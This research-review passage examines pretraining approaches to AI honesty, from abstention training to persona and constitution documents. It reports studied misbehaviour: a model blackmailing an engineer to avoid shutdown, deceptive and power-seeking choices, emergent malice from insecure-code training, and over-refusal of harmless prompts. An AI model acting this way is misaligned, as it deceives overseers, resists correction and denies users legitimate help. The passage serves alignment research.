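In the tests of "I don't know", the same question appears with several versions of the first add-on, one of which lacks the fact. The right reply therefore depends on what the model currently knows, so the model can't just memorise which questions to answer with "I don't know".

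The habit transferred to real knowledge. The model generally gave more plain answers about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, and more hedges or abstentions about obscure ones. But the gains over an existing method that trains on real questions were tiny. Abstention on unknown questions rose from 85.3% to 85.6%, and mistaken abstention on known questions fell from 35.5% to 33.6%. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version with the hedges placed at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the link to familiarity contributed. They also started with a finished base model, which had already learned from the web how people hedge.

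### A minimal pretraining experiment

A first test could use invented people and one kind of fact, their birthplace. Each person would appear on 100 pages of the corpus. The birthplace would be mentioned on all 100 pages for a third of the people, on five pages for another third, and on none for the rest. Since all the names would be equally familiar, the model couldn't succeed just by abstaining on unfamiliar ones.

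The corpus would also contain exchanges in which someone asks where one of these people was born. Four versions of the corpus would differ only in the replies:

| Corpus | Birthplace on 100 pages | On 5 pages | On no page |
|---|---|---|---|
| No admissions | Plain answer | Plain answer | Plain answer |
| Tied to coverage | Plain answer | "I think it's..." | "I don't know" |
| Shuffled | A third of each reply | A third of each reply | A third of each reply |
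| Reversed | "I don't know" | "I think it's..." | Plain answer |

The last three corpora contain equal numbers of plain answers, hedges and admissions of ignorance. Researchers would pretrain one model from scratch on each version, mixed into the same ordinary text, and then ask about people who never appeared in the exchanges. If a model can use its own memory as a cue, these are roughly the rates of "I don't know" to expect:

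| Corpus | Birthplace on 100 pages | On no page |
|---|---|---|
| No admissions | 0% | 0% |
| Tied to coverage | 0% | 100% |
| Shuffled | 33% | 33% |
| Reversed | 100% | 0% |

If the model can't use such a cue, the last three corpora should all produce about 33% in both columns. The most important comparison is between the tied and shuffled corpora, because they contain the same amount of hedging and differ only in where it is placed. The ordinary text will contain hedges too, so the actual rates will differ from these.

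As in the test by Kusuma and colleagues, a model may not remember a birthplace even if it appears on five pages of its training data. The researchers should therefore also start each model's reply with "The birthplace is" and count how often it answers correctly over many samples. Honest hedges would be more common for the birthplaces that the model gets wrong more often.

Questions that test a model's uncertainty shouldn't offer "unknown" as an option, because a high score can then reflect the format more than any doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models picked the random word "Triangular" more than 30% of the time when a logic test offered it as an extra choice. Models chose random words almost as often as "Unknown".

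Once the basic comparison works, the researchers could lower the share of exchanges that admit ignorance to 20% or 5%, or replace "I don't know" with "No idea, sorry". They could also ask the model about a kind of fact that never appeared in the exchanges, such as a person's employer, to see whether it admits ignorance there too.

The experiment would take modest compute. SYNTH's 350-million-parameter model is a sensible size because its uncertainty markers carried some information, while those of the 56-million-parameter model did not. Pleias trained the larger model in about 54 hours on 16 GPUs, or roughly 860 GPU-hours, so four runs would take about 3,500. Rerunning SYNTH's 600-million-parameter model with only positive questions would take about 840 GPU-hours, and the replacement questions would also have to be written.

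Researchers could run a larger version by changing the replies in the Pile's question-and-answer pages and retraining a Pythia model on the edited text. They could then use the test by Kusuma and colleagues, which has 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions in its validation set. Giving all these models harmful requests too would show whether learning to admit ignorance also makes a base model refuse more often.

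## Writing an honest character into the pretraining corpus

Some researchers try to give a model an honest character before post-training, instead of teaching it separately when to say "I don't know". They add text about AI systems that behave well, or text in the voice of such a system, and expect the finished assistant to resemble it. In experiments published in 2026, such text changed which options models favour in moral dilemmas, sometimes by a lot. None of these experiments measured whether the text makes a model more likely to admit when it doesn't know an answer.

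### The persona hypothesis

A persona is a consistent character, with its own traits and values, that a model can imitate from its training text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the reasoning behind many of these proposals. To predict a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Over a whole corpus, it learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea as their own and cite versions from 2022 onwards.

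The hypothesis explains some odd results of fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people, although the training examples contained only code. Someone who plants security holes unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows only obedience. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This result is the most relevant to pretraining, because it suggests that describing a character can change a model's behaviour.

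Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and one of their tests suggests that it leaves something out. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote as the user as well as what it wrote as the assistant.

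The hypothesis also applies to refusals that claim ignorance. Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to reply "I don't know" or "I can't say", but "I don't know" is false. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false reply will select a character that is more willing to lie in general. The model that wrote the refusals in *Safety Pretraining* was told to state an inability to help, so if the prediction is right, those refusals could make a model less honest as well as safer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

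### What the corpus adds to post-training

In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, the hypothesis treats each post-training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a base model considers only two characters for the assistant. The candid one admits ignorance on 80% of the questions it can't answer, and the bluffer on 20%. Both answer easy questions correctly. The candid character's probability then develops as follows:

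| At the start | After a correct answer to an easy question | After one admission of ignorance | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 99.9% |

Both characters would answer the easy question the same way, so it doesn't help tell them apart. One admission of ignorance leaves a large gap between the two starting points, and five almost close it. If post-training contains enough examples that separate the characters, it hardly matters which one the corpus made more likely. The case for changing the corpus therefore depends on post-training being too narrow to separate them in every situation.

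### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves like the AIs described in its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For two more, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents include news articles, textbook chapters and film plots.

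The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own ends through deception, a grab for power or something similar. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They did not cover the other 1,503. These are the shares of misaligned choices by the base models, which were told that they were an AI assistant:

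| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect was just as strong in situations the documents didn't cover, so memorised answers to particular questions can't explain it. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the model may partly have learned to recognise what an approved option sounds like.

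All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on demonstrations and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. This remaining gap is what we would expect from the narrowness argument, because the safety data in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, whereas the test questions concern deception and power-seeking.

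Oddly, after post-training, the model with bad examples also chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unchanged text, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues point to the same explanation as for the models trained on 4chan posts, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to suppress later. That is plausible, but it complicates the idea that an assistant turns out like the AIs in its corpus. Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant, but after post-training this was true only in some of the runs that added the bad examples late.

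Tice and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. Two-option questions show a model's inclination, but not what it would do in a long task. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and the team could afford only one run per condition. To compensate, they averaged results over eight versions of each prompt and checked them at several points during midtraining.

Some of the questions concern deception, but none of the published scores measures whether a model recognises its own ignorance. PopQA, one of the general ability tests, comes close because it asks about many obscure subjects. After post-training, the model trained with good examples answered 10% of its questions correctly, and the one trained on unchanged text answered 11%. "I don't know" would usually have been the honest reply to the remaining 90% or so, but the score doesn't show how often either model gave it.

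### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a character comment on the pretraining corpus in the first person, whereas documents about well-behaved AIs describe a character from outside. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles in six areas, including honesty and epistemics, which covers admitting uncertainty and not feigning confidence. They then gave a language model this constitution and the first part of a web page, and had it write a short first-person reflection, which a program inserted where that part ended. In an invented example, a reflection halfway down an advertisement for a herbal diabetes cure might read: "I wouldn't repeat this to someone who is ill, because the page gives no evidence for it."

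The reflections appear in about 10% of the documents. These are all the documents that a classifier rated as harmful, plus a random selection of harmless ones with the same number of tokens. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. A special token in front of each one marks the change of speaker, and the same token later introduces the assistant's replies in post-training. The team also prevented the model from using a reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it learned the original text as if nothing had been inserted.

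The main models have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. They differ in when they saw the reflections:

| Model | Reflections |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Filtered | None, and no training on harmful pages |
| From the start | Throughout pretraining |
| Midtraining only | All in the last stage |
| Both | Throughout, then all of them again in the last stage |

Afterwards, all five went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the character's voice.

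The two models that saw reflections from the start did best on a multiple-choice test of the constitution. Each question lists four defensible actions, only one of which fits the constitution, and the models must choose without seeing the text. On the harder questions, the model with reflections from the start beat the midtraining-only model by about 14 percentage points. In separate two-option dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it also chose the risky action less often, by about 18 points compared with the ordinary model and 19 compared with the midtraining-only model.

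The result that bears most closely on honesty comes from the same dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them counts as choosing truthfulness, while hiding them so that patients keep the drug counts as choosing care. Minder and colleagues treated each choice as a win for one value over another and used the results to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the two models trained with reflections from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the other three.

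This difference is striking, but the evidence for it is weaker than a comparison of two models against three suggests. The model that saw the reflections twice continued from a late checkpoint of the one that saw them from the start, so the two share most of their training and aren't independent evidence. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, all the models had the same priorities as the ordinary large one. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. That fits the growth in other scores, but the effect on the ranking has appeared at only one scale.

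The labels in the dilemmas were also unreliable. When two language models checked the tags that mark an action as risky, only 43% were clearly correct. The team kept only the dilemmas with correct tags, and reports that the models ranked in the same order whichever dilemmas it used.

### From the start or only at the end

The two studies found different effects of timing. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout training. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in a final extra 1% of training, with about a tenth as many added tokens. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding reflections only in midtraining was enough to make the model resist harmful requests, but it hardly improved constitution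 following and didn't change the ranking of values.

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of text better than the study that varied the timing of refusal data, because their early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens. But the early model learned each page and its reflection together, whereas the late model had already learned the page, so only the loss on the reflection counted in its later training. An experiment with the smaller models suggests that part of the apparent advantage of an early start could come from learning page and reflection together. When the researchers gave a model reflections from the start but ignored the loss on the harmful pages, it followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary model. The cases aren't identical, though, because that model never learned the harmful pages at all.

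The type of text may explain the rest of the disagreement. Documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses well closely resemble the test questions, so a small amount just before the test may be enough. Reflections on ordinary web pages have much less to do with dilemmas, so a model may need more time to connect the two.

### When post-training doesn't match

Minder and colleagues call the link between the character in the corpus and the finished assistant "persona binding". To test it, they replaced the post-training replies in the character's voice with the original replies from public datasets, keeping the same user prompts. The reflections' special benefit in the risk dilemmas then largely disappeared. Constitution following and resistance to harmful requests depended much less on whether the post-training replies matched the character in the corpus.

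In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The ordinary model then never cited that article. The model with reflections from the start still cited it about 21% as often as it did after full post-training, so some of what it had learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant without further examples. Later training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, though they remained stronger in those with early reflections. Adding one safety example for every 20 chemistry texts mostly reversed the weakening.

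Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects a persona but "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. They used one short round of fine-tuning on single exchanges, without preference training or reinforcement learning, and they list reinforcement learning as an open problem.

In the same study, SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, refused 33% of harmless prompts. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned its base model with their own method instead, it refused 17%, about the same as some of their own small models. Most of the excess therefore came from SafeLM's post-training rather than from the refusals in its corpus.

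### Constitution documents and stories at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried a similar approach with much larger models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on machine-written documents about this constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. This training came after ordinary pretraining but before any chat fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it is closest to midtraining. They did not pretrain a model from scratch on such text.

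The main test is a fictional scenario in which an AI learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The model blackmailed him in 65% of runs without the documents, and in 19% with a large set of documents and stories. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a smaller model trained on tasks that targeted harmlessness.

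Kutasov and colleagues give an explanation of the blackmail similar to the persona hypothesis. They suggest that where safety training leaves gaps, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that post-training improves one character's behaviour more than that of others.

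Kutasov and colleagues also converted their documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and did better on a hallucination test about it. The researchers suspect that a chat may teach the model the fact, but may also teach it that the assistant makes something up when asked about this topic, since the model doesn't yet know the answer. If so, developers should teach new facts through ordinary documents and use question-and-answer text only for what the model already knows. However, the test covered a single subject, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

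The study also weakens the claim that values must come from pretraining, since post-training can evidently change a model a good deal if the examples give reasons. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 chat examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour on three such scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on a tenth as much text, in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

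It is uncertain how far any of this extends beyond the test situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training directly on scenarios like the test improved test scores but not results on a broader audit. They also found that, after constitution training, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, so the assistant had not fully adopted the character as its own.

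### Telling the truth and knowing when you don't know it

In the dilemma about fabricated trial results, the AI knows that the results are fabricated, and the dilemma tests whether it will say so despite the consequences. The benchmark defines truthfulness as accurate, honest and transparent communication, and another of its dilemmas asks whether an AI should disclose that it is an AI, which it also already knows. But a model may not have learned who discovered tabun, so it could rank truthfulness above every other value and still wrongly and confidently answer "Fritz Haber".

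Minder and colleagues test models on constitution following, the dilemmas, resistance to harmful requests, general ability and over-refusal, but not on calibration or abstention. The closest measures are the truthfulness ranking and a category of dilemmas about deception, both of which concern what an AI does with knowledge it has.

Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. This is reasonable for comparing values, and the probabilities do contain a preference. But the method leaves out the hedges and refusals that this report is about, and a hedge might be an honest reply to such a dilemma. The measured preference is also far from what a user would see. On the constitution test, the small models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time when asked for a letter,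 so the researchers had to show each question in four different orders and add up the probabilities to cancel this bias.

The copying problem also applies to an honest character. Suppose the character can answer 95 of 100 questions and admits that it can't answer the other five, while the model has learned only 60 of the answers. If the model imitates the character faithfully, it will answer at least 35 questions without knowing the answer.

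The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are not designed to match the character's ignorance to the model's. A larger model with 35 billion parameters wrote them without information about what the trained model would remember. The researchers selected and tuned that larger model for relevance, specificity, a connection to the constitution and the right tone. None of these criteria measures whether a reflection's certainty is justified. SYNTH's uncertainty markers at least depend on what the source passages contain.

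The persona hypothesis doesn't imply that a model will be calibrated either. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who believes water boils at 50°C. Every character this author writes, however honest, will give the wrong temperature. The hypothesis is about what a character intends, but the model's abilities, including its ability to tell which facts it has learned, limit how well it can carry out those intentions.

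These proposals may still work, because base models already have calibrated probabilities and some internal signs of whether they are about to answer correctly. They may lack only a reason to put this information into words. An honest character could supply one, if the model learns the principle "say only what you know" and applies it to its own knowledge instead of the character's. The dilemmas show that models sometimes apply principles from such text to new situations, but the published results don't establish whether they would apply this one to their own memory.

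Two of the studies came close to addressing this question. Kutasov and colleagues produced one set of chat training examples with an instruction to recognise the limits of one's knowledge and be forthright about them, but they scored the resulting model on blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Minder and colleagues studied what models come to believe by mixing documents about invented sciences into their corpus, with reflections on some and not on others. They didn't test whether the reflections make a model more willing to admit what it hasn't learned. The documents and models they released could be used to test this with questions about the invented facts, which a model could have learned only from that corpus.
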